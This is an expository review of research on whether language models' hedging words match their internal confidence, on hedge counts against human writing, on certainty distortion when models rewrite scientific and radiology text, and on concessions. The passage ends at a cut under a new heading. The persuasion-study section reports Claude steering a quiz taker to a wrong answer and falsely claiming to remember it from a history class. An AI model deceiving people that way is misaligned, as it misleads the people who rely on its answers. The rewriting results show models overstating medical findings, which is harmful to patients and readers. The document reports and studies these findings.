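Scores of this kind depend on how people understand each word. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* avoids this by defining a marker's value as the model's accuracy on answers that contain it. GPT-4o, for example, wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers to a set of yes/no questions and was right in 20 of them, so the phrase had a value of 64.5%.

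They calculated such values for seven models on seven datasets covering general knowledge, school mathematics, medicine and law, then used the values to predict accuracy on new questions. The predictions were off by an average of 8.2 percentage points on questions from the same dataset and 17.7 points on questions from other datasets.

They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, and the average error was 16.6 points. So a marker with a known record was usually more accurate than the model's own number on a familiar task, and usually a little less accurate on an unfamiliar one. GPT-4o was an exception on familiar tasks, where its markers were off by 8.6 points, compared with 7.6 for its numbers.

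The ranking of markers by accuracy was unstable as well, with an average rank correlation of 0.21 between datasets. If answers with "quite sure" are right more often than answers with "likely" on medical questions, the same may not hold on legal ones. The difficulty of the questions seems to matter more than the word. A marker's accuracy on a dataset correlated with the model's overall accuracy there, at 0.76 on average. On easy questions, even answers containing "might be" are mostly right.

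One of the paper's criticisms of the models is too harsh. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had any marker with an accuracy below 10%, and the researchers regard this scarcity as a serious failure to express uncertainty. But most of the datasets use yes/no or multiple-choice questions, on which a pure guess is right at least a fifth of the time, so even a model that hedged perfectly would rarely produce such a marker.

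These results concern factual calibration. A model can be poorly calibrated because its wording doesn't follow its confidence or because its confidence is misplaced. Telling these causes apart requires comparing the markers with the model's intrinsic confidence.

### Predicting confidence from a marker

Liu and Cohan made that comparison in May 2026, again estimating confidence from 20 new answers. For a marker $E$ that appears in $S$ sentences on a given task, marker internal confidence is

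$$\text{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \text{ containing } E} \text{conf}(s)$$

Suppose a model writes "I think" in four sentences while answering a local history quiz, and its confidence in them is 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45. The marker internal confidence of "I think" is then the average of these values, 0.70.

A researcher can now use 0.70 to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. If the model writes "I think" in three more history answers, with confidences of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.75, the prediction is off by an average of 0.10. If it also writes "I think" three times in an arithmetic quiz, with confidences of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90, the prediction based on history answers is too low by an average of 0.25.

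Liu and Cohan did this for 13 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama families. The 11 datasets ranged from obscure facts and science exams to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They prompted each model to hedge its answer precisely, use at most one marker per sentence, and write no more than two or three sentences.

Another language model then picked out the markers and merged variants such as "possible" and "possibly". In a hand check of 300 samples, it had found all the markers, and 97% of its picks were correct. The researchers discarded sentences with more than one marker but kept those with no hedge, treating the absence of a hedge as a marker with its own value.

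They describe each model with seven measures:

| What the measure compares | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|
| A marker's value with the confidence of new sentences from the same task (average error) | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| A marker's value with the confidence of sentences from a different task (average error) | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| One marker's values on different tasks (relative spread) | 0.11 to 0.40 |
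| Different markers' values on the same task (relative spread) | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| The order of the markers on two tasks (rank correlation) | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| A marker's value with the model's accuracy, task by task (correlation) | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| A marker's value with the model's banded faithfulness score, task by task (correlation) | −0.66 to 0.68 |

Relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If "probably" averages 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 on three tasks, its relative spread is about 0.16. A dependable vocabulary would have a low spread for each marker across tasks and a high spread between markers.

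### The same hedge at different levels of confidence

The errors within a task are modest, and part of them is noise from sampling 20 answers. This noise averages about 0.08 when the true confidence is 0.70.

But a small error doesn't prove that the marker is informative. If a model is about 90% sure of nearly everything it writes on a task, a reader could predict its confidence just as well by ignoring the markers and always guessing 90%.

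The error was larger across tasks for all 13 models, rising from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5 but only from 0.11 to 0.13 for Qwen3-32B. Liu and Cohan conclude that larger models within a family are consistently more stable. That holds fairly well for the Qwen3 models, but GPT-5 did no better across tasks than GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of its family, and worse than GPT-5-Mini.

Three of Qwen3-32B's hedges show how much a value can move:

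| Hedge | Obscure facts (PopQA) | Science exam questions (SciQ) | Spotting fabricated answers (HaluEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

This model's confidence in its answer is higher when it writes "possibly" about a science question than when it writes "probably" about the director of an obscure film. Its "possibly" corresponds to a confidence of 0.86 on one task and 0.24 on another. A reader therefore can't convert the word into a level of confidence without knowing how difficult the subject is for the model.

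Task difficulty seems to explain much of this variation. In eight of the 13 models, the correlation between a marker's value and the model's accuracy across tasks was 0.60 or more. So the topic of the question is often a better clue to the model's confidence than the hedge in the answer.

### Different hedges at the same level of confidence

Liu and Cohan report that the relative spread between markers on a task runs from 0.17 to 0.29, and call these values quite low. But their results table gives a spread of 0.16 for GPT-5 and only 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini models in the study. The lower figures strengthen their conclusion, since the newest models distinguish least between markers.

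The two Gemini 3 models also have the smallest errors across tasks, at 0.12 and 0.13, and the most stable markers. Much of that stability seems to come from their markers all having nearly the same value, so a reader would learn less about confidence from these models' choice of words than from that of most of the others.

The markers could also be bunched together because the model was equally sure of everything. Liu and Cohan reject this explanation because confidence within a task generally ranged from 0 to 1. That is weak evidence, since one sentence at each extreme would produce that range even if all the rest were near 0.9. Counting how often confidence was low would be a better check.

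The confidence of individual sentences overlaps even more than the averages suggest. On PopQA, the average confidence for the six hedges that Liu and Cohan list for Qwen3-32B follows a sensible order, from 0.66 for "probably" to 0.50 for "possibly". But the confidence of the sentences containing each word has a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.18. If those values follow a bell curve, a random "probably" sentence will have higher confidence than a random "possibly" sentence about 75% of the time, and higher confidence than a random "likely" sentence only about 55% of the time.

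Models sometimes hedge statements in which they have high confidence. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, yet its confidence was 1.00, meaning that none of the new answers counted against the statement. GPT-5 answered another question with "It was likely Brent", also with a confidence of 1.00. Liu and Cohan found that mismatches with human usage were concentrated in hedges of this sort. Hedges used with low confidence tended to be more faithful.

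They also tried a prompt that told models they had excellent awareness of their own confidence. Earlier work had shown that this brought hedging closer to human usage. But in all four models they tested, the spread between markers shrank, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1-8B.

### Why the order of the markers looks stable

The study's most encouraging result is the rank correlation, which was 0.68 or higher in 11 of the 13 models. This suggests that the markers keep roughly the same order from task to task even if their values change. If that were right, a reader could at least tell which of two statements a model was surer of.

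Much of this stability disappears when the unhedged sentences are left out. The median for the 13 models falls from 0.77 to 0.39. Qwen3-32B falls from 0.88 to 0.27, GPT-5 from 0.83 to 0.33, and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.76 to 0.03. Qwen3-1.7B stays level, and only Llama 3.3-70B rises, from 0.68 to 0.80.

A small example shows how one category can have so much influence. Suppose that on a history quiz a model is surest of its unhedged sentences, followed by those with "likely", "probably" and "possibly". On an arithmetic quiz, the order is the same except that "likely" and "probably" swap places. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.8, but it falls to 0.5 if the unhedged sentences are left out. Those sentences raise the correlation because they rank first on both quizzes, even though they don't help tell one hedge from another.

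Still, the order of the hedges is partly consistent across tasks. In 10 of the 11 tasks, "might" and "possibly" had the lowest values of the six words listed for Qwen3-32B. Liu and Cohan also found that the values tend to cluster, more clearly in larger models. A larger model may therefore have two or three rough levels of hedging, with several interchangeable words at each.

### What a reader can infer

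For most of these models, readers can learn something about the model's certainty from whether a sentence contains a hedge. If one answer says the Mill Lane bridge opened in 1931 and another says it probably did, the model is likely to be less sure of the second. Comparing "probably" with "likely" adds almost nothing, but comparing "probably" with "possibly" can help a little, as long as both come from the same model and concern the same kind of question.

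A hedge doesn't always mean that the model is less confident. When GPT-5 answered science exam questions, its unhedged sentences had an average confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for those containing "most likely".

### Is resampling a fair measure of confidence?

All of these conclusions depend on how the researchers estimate confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models from different families 100 trivia questions, then drew three more answers to each question. All three extra answers matched the original wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Agreement between samples also predicted correctness less well than the confidence figure the models gave when asked.

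Such errors matter less for faithful calibration, which doesn't require the answer to be true. Three extra samples are far fewer than the 20 that Liu and Cohan used.

More seriously, other ways of estimating confidence can give different results. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them on models that write out long working before they answer. The first uses the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. The second combines word probabilities with the model's internal activations and carries confidence forward from earlier steps. The third, a form of resampling, has the model continue ten times from the same point in its working, and a judge counts how many continuations are consistent with the original step.

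For the same text, the wording appeared to follow the model's confidence fairly well or hardly at all, depending on how the researchers estimated confidence. Across whole pieces of working, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 with word probabilities and 0.10 with resampling. For single steps, it was 0.45 with word probabilities, 0.16 with resampling and 0.21 with the estimate based on internal activations.

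Both figures depend on how uncertainty was measured. Word probabilities reflect phrasing as well as belief. A sentence can continue in many ways after "perhaps", so the probabilities may be low partly because the model has hedged, which would inflate the correlation. Resampling can understate the correlation in long reasoning, because a model can look unsure when it takes a different but equally good next step without doubting the original one. Resampling is much more reliable for short answers with one correct value, such as a date, and the evidence for a weak link there is fairly strong. It is still unclear how strong the link is in long reasoning.

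### Hedging with and without instructions

To check whether their limit of one marker per sentence distorted the results, Liu and Cohan removed it for three models. The average was then about 1.0 to 1.4 hedges per sentence, depending on the task, which suggests that the limit was not very artificial.

A bigger concern is that the prompt also told models to provide "only your hedged answer", even when the limit was removed. A model that follows this instruction literally will hedge even when it is certain. This could explain "It was likely Brent", and it could also push the values of the hedges upwards and closer together. So the study shows how models hedge on request, and their spontaneous hedges could be more informative.

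A test from November 2026 suggests that they aren't much better, at least as a guide to accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail missing, and didn't mention hedging. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

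Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge did indicate a higher chance of error. But the models seldom hedged, and 75.3% of their wrong answers had no hedge. If a reader saw one right and one wrong answer, picked at random, and guessed which was wrong from the strength of the wording, the guess would be correct 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A model that answers an incomplete question has to guess what the question is about. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of these questions. When they did answer, they were wrong in 52.0% of cases, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

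The 75.3% figure for unhedged errors depends partly on how Sadi and colleagues defined hedging. They classed "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, and reserved the label "hedged" for stronger signs of doubt such as "I think" and "might". Under the definition used in most linguistic work, some of those errors would count as hedged. The two raters also agreed poorly at first, with a kappa of 0.50, and reached perfect agreement only after rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging.

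In other systems, hedges have matched accuracy more consistently. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a question-answering system that handles conflicts between a model's memory and the documents it retrieves. With a Qwen model, claims from memory were right 79.9% of the time when worded confidently, 41.7% when worded with expressions like "likely" and 28.3% with expressions like "not sure". A Llama model gave the same order, at 70.9%, 51.2% and 30.0%. These are three broad groups of expressions, so the result fits the idea that models have a few rough levels of hedging.

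The system also produces notes with a well-calibrated numerical confidence, and if the model uses them when it writes, its wording can reflect that confidence. Coverage was again a problem, since the Qwen model used none of these expressions in 67% of its answers.

Training may also help. The small models in *It's All Training* (2026) learned from examples that marked claims as confident or uncertain. In the three larger ones, output was less factual when uncertain markers dominated the reasoning, and the best model's factuality score fell from 0.50 to 0.41. In the smallest, the markers made no difference. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) targets faithfulness directly. Without such help, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges were badly calibrated under ordinary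 prompts.

### Longer and more ordinary writing

Nearly all of this research uses questions with short, checkable answers. But someone who asks a chatbot for advice on a contract gets several paragraphs, and many of the hedges in them may not express doubt. *UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark for uncertainty in long answers, notes that little work has checked whether models express uncertainty accurately claim by claim in such text. The tests are also mostly in English, but Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found worse calibration in six other languages.

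A link between hedges and confidence is arguably easiest to find in answers to short questions. Each answer makes one or two claims, there is little reason to be polite, and a researcher can tell exactly which claim a hedge applies to. If the link is weak there, it would be surprising to find a stronger one in essays. Essays could still show one, because a longer text gives a model room to explain what it is unsure of and why, but a count of markers would miss that explanation.

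The nearest evidence on longer text comes from the working of reasoning models, and it suggests that hedges can mislead readers about a model's confidence. Gani and colleagues compared an ordinary version of Llama 3.1-8B with one that had received extra training on long worked solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the median length of the output rose from about 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 7,300, and average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46. The longer text was full of hesitation, self-questioning and correction. Yet the model's estimated confidence rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79 when measured from word probabilities and from 0.84 to 0.89 when internal activations were also used.

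## How much of a hedge count comes from genre, prompt and language?

Genre and prompt can change a hedge count several times over, even when the writer is equally sure each time. Suppose the engineer who inspects the Mill Lane bridge expresses the same opinion in a technical report ("the north pier may have moved"), a sign for the gate ("Danger: keep off") and a message to a colleague ("pier's shifted I reckon"). A stance lexicon will probably find a hedge only in the report, since the sign has none and few lists contain "reckon". Models' output also varies with genre and prompt, so a figure such as "seven hedges per thousand words" means little without a comparison to the same kind of text, written to the same instructions.

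### Essays by GPT-4 and by students

The gap between a model and people looks enormous in the essays that Jiang and Hyland compared. They had GPT-4 write on the same topics as the students, including boxing, fox hunting and the European Union, and counted the markers on Hyland's list in both sets:

| | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 145 | 145 |
| Words | 72,819 | 78,060 |
| Hedges (per 1,000 words) | 543 (7.46) | 1,659 (21.25) |
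| Boosters (per 1,000 words) | 222 (3.05) | 771 (9.88) |
| Self-mention (per 1,000 words) | 6 (0.08) | 250 (3.20) |

To test whether chance could explain the difference in hedges, they used the log-likelihood statistic. It compares each observed count $O$ with $E$, the count we would expect if both groups hedged at the same rate. The two sets together have 2,202 hedges in 150,879 words. At equal rates, GPT-4 would have written 72,819 × 2,202/150,879 of them, or about 1,063, and the students about 1,139. The statistic is then

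$$LL = 2\sum O \ln\frac{O}{E} = 2\left(543 \ln\frac{543}{1063} + 1659 \ln\frac{1659}{1139}\right) \approx 518$$

Anything above about 3.8 is significant at the 5% level. The formula overstates significance because it treats every word as an independent draw, when hedges bunch together in particular essays. But even if the counts varied five times as much as the formula assumes, the corrected figure would be about 104, so the difference is real. The statistic also grows with the amount of text, so its size doesn't show how far apart the two styles are. With a tenth of the words and the same rates, the uncorrected figure would be 52.

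Much of the gap comes from "would", which the students used 599 times and GPT-4 only 18. The word suits an argument about what would happen if Parliament banned boxing. Without it, the students' rate falls to 13.6 hedges per thousand words and GPT-4's to 7.2, so the ratio between them drops from 2.8 to 1.9. GPT-4 used "often" more than the students (125 times to 49), but "often" indicates how frequently something happens and needn't express doubt. The students used "perhaps", "probably", "possibly" and "maybe", which plainly express doubt, 86 times, and GPT-4 used them 6 times.

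GPT-4 used fewer hedges than the students, but it also used less than a third as many boosters. An impersonal style explains both low counts better than a confident one does, especially as GPT-4 almost never referred to itself. The same four counts can make GPT-4 look very slightly more cautious than the students or more assertive, depending on how they are combined. GPT-4 wrote 2.4 hedges for every booster and the students wrote 2.2, which suggests more caution. But on the net stance score that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, boosters minus hedges per 100 words, GPT-4 scored −0.44 and the students −1.14, which suggests more assertiveness.

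The prompt may have encouraged that style. For the transport essays, Jiang and Hyland told GPT-4 that it was an expert in academic writing and asked for 16 essays "with a persuasive writing style". That request could explain the missing hedges, although it should have produced more boosters, not fewer. They wrote only one prompt per topic, so they couldn't measure how much the wording mattered. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may write quite differently.

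The comparison also depends on the human baseline. The research articles in Hyland's earlier study had 14.5 hedges per thousand words, and the students used nearly 50% more. Jiang and Hyland suggest that the students may have been inexperienced and overloaded their essays with stance markers. GPT-4 hedged about a third as often as the students and about half as often as the published academics.

### Persuading people by chat

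The gap was smaller when models and people had the same job in a live conversation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paired people taking a ten-question quiz with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (DeepSeek v3 in a follow-up experiment). The persuader had to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The human persuaders used hedges about 40% more often than the models, whereas the students in the essay comparison used them nearly three times as often as GPT-4. Both comparisons drew their hedges from Hyland's work, but in the chat study no one checked each match by hand.

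The models sounded sure of whichever answer the researchers had assigned, so their wording can't have depended much on what they took to be true. Claude wrongly told one quiz taker that Darwin's ship was the *Endeavour*, and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. Human persuaders averaged 14 words per question, while Claude averaged 70 and DeepSeek 51, so the researchers were comparing quick messages with short paragraphs.

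Claude won agreement on 67.5% of questions and the human persuaders on 59.9%. Claude's scarcity of hedges doesn't seem to explain the difference, because hedging didn't predict whether people agreed. Words such as "absolutely" and "completely", which Liu and colleagues call maximisers and count separately from boosters, did predict agreement, and Claude used more of them. Claude used fewer of the words on the booster list, which includes "so", "right", "too" and "well". "Absolutely" would be a booster in most of the lexicons described earlier, so whether Claude used more or fewer boosters than people depends on how the researcher divides the list. A 2026 study finds more performed hesitancy in models than in people, so the comparison can even reverse depending on which feature researchers count.

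### Scientific writing before and after ChatGPT

If chatbots hedge less than people, hedging might have declined in fields where researchers now write with their help. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, looked for changes in 638,937 abstracts from two servers where researchers post papers before peer review. Three of their four collections came from arXiv (AI, statistics and quantitative biology) and one from medRxiv, which covers medicine. For each collection they fitted this model to the monthly averages:

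$$\text{hedging in month } t = a + b\,t + c\,S_t + d\,M_t + \text{error}$$

Here $a$ is the starting level, and $b$ is the monthly trend before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. $S_t$ switches from 0 to 1 in that month, so $c$ measures any jump. $M_t$ counts the months since then, so $d$ is the change in the trend.

The yearly trend in hedging shifted downwards in all three arXiv collections and upwards in medRxiv. The change, in standard deviations per year, was −1.31 in AI, −0.98 in statistics, −0.56 in quantitative biology and +0.81 in medicine. A negative figure can mean that hedging was still rising, but more slowly. For example, a field that went from adding three hedges per 10,000 words each year to adding one would have a change in trend of −2.

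Hubarava and Ineichen also extended each old trend through 2023 and 2024 and compared it with what researchers wrote. Hedging was about 0.9 standard deviations below the projection in statistics and quantitative biology, and about 0.9 above it in medicine. In AI, where the trend had changed most, they found no clear difference. They don't attribute any of these results to language models, and the direction of change wouldn't show whether models were responsible, because a writing tool that moved every field towards the same moderate rate would reduce hedging where it was common and increase it where it was rare.

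The change in hedging is less striking in full papers. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers from every meeting of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. The median paper had 98 hedges per 10,000 words in 1982 and 100 in 2026. Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 the median rose from 95.9 to 97.8, a smaller change than in most earlier three-year periods. Boosters rose from 42.5 to 49.4 over the same periods, the largest such shift in the conference's history.

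The hedge rate in research papers stayed flat, which is some evidence against applying the essay result to them. Kosch and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of model editing by late 2024. If that editing had cut hedges as severely as GPT-4's essays suggest, the rate should have fallen by about 14%, to roughly 82. This calculation is crude because light editing may leave an author's hedges in place. The rise in boosters is also hard to interpret, because the list includes "show" and "demonstrate", which researchers use to report results. Kosch and colleagues acknowledge that they measure "the availability of a stance marker rather than its function", and that they count a hedge inside a quotation the same as one of the paper's own.

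### How rewriting changes stated certainty

All these comparisons involve texts with different content. Rewriting tasks reduce that problem because the source sets how certain the output ought to sound. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such tasks in *From 'May' to 'Is'* to see whether models preserve the source's certainty. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase dropped the hedge and attributed the space to the disease.

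If $c$ is the certainty that a text expresses, the quantity of interest is

$$\delta = c(\text{rewrite}) - c(\text{source})$$

and certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which $\delta$ isn't zero. Older programs score each text separately, but they gave nearly everything a high score and missed subtle changes. Belem and colleagues therefore had a model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two texts directly. It saw them as "Text A" and "Text B", without knowing which was the original, and chose one of five verdicts from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two verdicts pointed in opposite directions, the researchers recorded a tie, and if they differed only in strength, they kept the milder one.

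They checked the judge against 129 people on 240 pairs. The people agreed with one another only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's rank correlation with their average verdict was 0.47, while a typical person's correlation with the average of the others was 0.34. So the judge is a better guide to the general view than one randomly chosen reader, but its verdict on a single pair deserves little trust. The distortion rate also counts a barely noticeable change the same as a change from "may" to "is".

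The models rewrote 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which the judge found a change in certainty, in either direction:

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
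| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The first two columns use the same sentences and models and differ only in the requested genre. When Belem and colleagues asked for a sentence fit for *The New York Times*, Claude and Gemini tended to drop the original hedge and write that scientists had "discovered" something. GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept phrases such as "We find", and its rate barely rose. The same judge detected a change in 23.9% of the sentences that journalists had written about these findings. The researchers warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, since nobody had asked the journalists to rewrite one sentence and preserve its meaning.

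Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The main exception was Llama, which lowered certainty more often than it raised it in radiology. Among larger models tested on the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty in 31.7% of rewrites and lowered it in 24.0%, but GPT-5.4 raised it in 15.1% and lowered it in 31.0%. At least one leading model therefore tended to make the news more tentative than the science.

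Repeated paraphrasing affected certainty differently in the two fields. Each model paraphrased its own output for up to five rounds, and the judge compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. In radiology, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty stayed roughly level. One possible reason is that the radiology sentences had more hedging to lose, with 4.84 epistemic markers per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific ones.

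Belem and colleagues partly reduced the distortion by telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. It fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. With these instructions, the models raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so an average over many rewrites would look unbiased even though about four in ten had changed the level of certainty.

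A smaller test in the same paper may matter most for reading a model's confidence from its words. The researchers measured how far each model supported or opposed the scientific claims it was rewriting, and compared this with how it had changed their certainty. The rank correlation was close to zero, at about −0.1, so the models weren't simply strengthening the claims they believed.

### Asking for a straight answer

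Users can remove most hedges by telling a model not to hedge. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high-school student's first paper, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 questions, each in three versions. One invited caveats, one was the bare question, and one added "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini then scored the answers for hedging from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

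| | Caveats invited | Bare question | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters of opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Matters of fact | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Prompt wording and question type each accounted for nearly half of the variation that remained after allowing for the other factors. The choice of model accounted for about 4%. A ranking of models from "cautious" to "confident" could therefore change with different questions or slightly different prompts.

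The paper attributes the effect to commanding tone, but "no maybes, no qualifiers" is an explicit instruction about hedges, so the models may simply have been following it. The measurements are rough, since each model answered each prompt once and a human rater gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini in only 67 of 100 cases. Still, a fall from 2.38 to 0.43 is too large for such errors to explain. In one answer, Claude declared that eating meat is unethical, then added, "You asked for no qualifiers, so I removed them," and called the result misleading. The other answers contained no sign that the prompt had removed the hedges.

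### Hedges in other languages

Comparing counts across languages is harder still, because languages hedge in different ways. Japanese speakers often soften a statement with a particle at the end of the sentence, as Terranova and colleagues note in their review of earlier work, while English and French rely more on modal verbs and adverbs. A translated English word list would miss many Japanese hedges and make the text look more confident than it is.

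Speakers of different languages may also interpret hedges differently. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of confidence in seven languages. For 80 answers in each language, native speakers gave the lowest and highest confidence the wording might convey. The midpoints of these ranges averaged 0.58 in Italian, 0.50 in English and 0.47 in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least certain answers relatively high, and Japanese speakers rated the most certain ones relatively low.

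The researchers attribute this to cultural and linguistic differences between readers. Part of it could come from the phrases themselves, because GPT-5 mini wrote new answers in each language and its "lowest" level may have been stronger in Italian than in German. The team checked samples by hand in English and Italian but relied on translations back into English for the other languages. Under either explanation, applying English values to Italian hedges would be misleading.

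The study tested 23 open-weight models with several measures of confidence and found that they were better calibrated in English than in other languages, though the difference from French wasn't statistically significant. Language still affected calibration after the researchers allowed for the models' lower accuracy outside English. The study didn't measure how often models hedge in each language, so it can't show whether a low hedge count in Japanese is normal.

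### Setting a matched baseline

The right baseline depends on what the researcher wants to claim. To show that a model hedges less than people do, the researcher needs human writing produced to the same brief, at a similar length, in the same language and for the same readers. To find out whether a model is unusually unsure about one topic, the best comparison is the same model's answers to the same prompt on other topics, and human writing is of little use. If the model has rewritten a text, the baseline is the original.

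Suppose a council has a model write forty 2,000-word reports on its bridges, and the one on Mill Lane has 18 hedges per thousand words. That looks high beside the 14.5 in Hyland's research articles. But suppose the other 39 reports average 17, with a standard deviation of 4. The usual way to express the difference is

$$z = \frac{\text{rate} - \text{baseline mean}}{\text{baseline standard deviation}} = \frac{18 - 17}{4} = 0.25$$

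so the Mill Lane report is ordinary. If the others averaged 9, with a standard deviation of 3, then $z$ would be 3 and the report would deserve a closer look. Counting each report as one observation also avoids the weakness of the log-likelihood test, which treats every word as independent.

The council should leave tone out of the prompt, since phrases such as "persuasive", "a clear judgment" or "only your hedged answer" can change the hedge count on their own. It could also generate all forty reports several times, varying the prompt's wording slightly each time. If Mill Lane stands out under only one version, the wording is the most likely cause. If it stands out under all of them, someone should read its hedges one by one, because they may be about the cost of the repairs rather than the state of the bridge.

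## Does conceding a point mean doubting the conclusion?

A writer can concede a point without doubting the conclusion. Someone who writes "Although the bridge is old, it is safe" admits that the bridge is old but may still be completely sure that it is safe. Concessions can even strengthen a case, because they deal with an objection before anyone else raises it. Some concessions do express doubt, but the word "although" doesn't show which ones, so lexicons that count it as a hedge can mislead. To tell the difference, readers have to look at what the writer goes on to claim or recommend.

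### What a concession denies

A concession grants one point and denies what that point would lead one to expect, such as that an old bridge is unsafe. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, take a definition from earlier linguistic work in which the two halves of a sentence, $A$ and $B$, point to opposite conclusions:

$$A \rightarrow C, \qquad B \rightarrow \text{not } C$$

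In "The bridge is handsome, but it needs two million pounds of repairs", the bridge's looks ($A$) are a reason to keep it ($C$), and the cost of repairs ($B$) is a reason not to. This is an indirect concession, because the reader has to infer that the bridge should not be kept. A direct concession states that conclusion, as in "The bridge is handsome, but the council should demolish it".

The arrows show what one would normally expect, not what logically follows. A bridge can be both handsome and fit only for demolition, so a speaker can accept both halves of the sentence without doubting either.

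### Facts, inferences and speech acts

In 1990 the linguist Eve Sweetser distinguished three kinds of concession by what the conceded point seems to stand in the way of.

A concession about facts acknowledges an obstacle to something that happened anyway, as in "Although the river flooded, the bridge stayed open." Floods tend to close bridges, but the writer may have seen both the flood and the open bridge, and so have no reason to doubt either.

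In a concession about inferences, the writer acknowledges evidence against the conclusion, as in "Although the foundation stone says 1929, the bridge opened in 1931." The stone might lead someone to infer an earlier date, but it couldn't have prevented an opening in 1931.

A concession about speech acts grants a reason for not saying something, as in "The bridge opened in 1931, although you probably know that already." The reader's knowledge makes the sentence less worth writing but has no bearing on the date. A stance lexicon would count "probably" as a hedge here, even though the writer states the date without qualification.

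Of the three kinds of concession, only a concession about inferences always includes evidence that should make the writer less sure. A concession about facts can also include such evidence when the outcome is still unknown, as in "Although the river will rise, the bridge will hold".

The conjunction gives some indication of the type of concession. According to *A corpus-based study of concessive conjunctions in three L1-varieties of English* (2017), British, Canadian and New Zealand writers and speakers typically use "although" and "though" for speech-act concessions, while "even though" tends to introduce concessions about facts. But linguists often define the speech-act type broadly enough to include "The repairs helped, although not much", where the concession weakens the claim. So a reader still has to check each "although" in context.

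### Why "but" and "while" are ambiguous

Some of the most common concessive words have other uses. Toosarvandani points out that "but" implies a denied expectation in some sentences, such as "The bridge is old but safe", and only an opposition in others, such as "The north pier is tall but the south pier is short", where nobody would expect the piers to match. Winterstein, in *Linking argumentativity and information structure in adversatives*, argues that a single meaning can cover both uses, but a program that counts "but" would still have to tell them apart.

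"While" can also refer to time:

- **Time:** "While engineers repaired the pier, the council closed the road."
- **Contrast:** "The north pier is stone, while the south pier is brick."
- **Concession:** "While the pier has cracks, it is safe."

König observes in *Concessive connectives in English* that several other types of sentence can take on a concessive meaning in the right context, but a sentence explicitly marked as concessive can't be read as anything else. A researcher who searches only for "although" will therefore find few false matches but will miss most concessions. In the online arguments that Musi and colleagues studied, "but" occurred 10,311 times and "although" 171 times. A concession may also have no marker, as in "The bridge is a hundred years old. It is perfectly safe."

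### Conceding to strengthen a case

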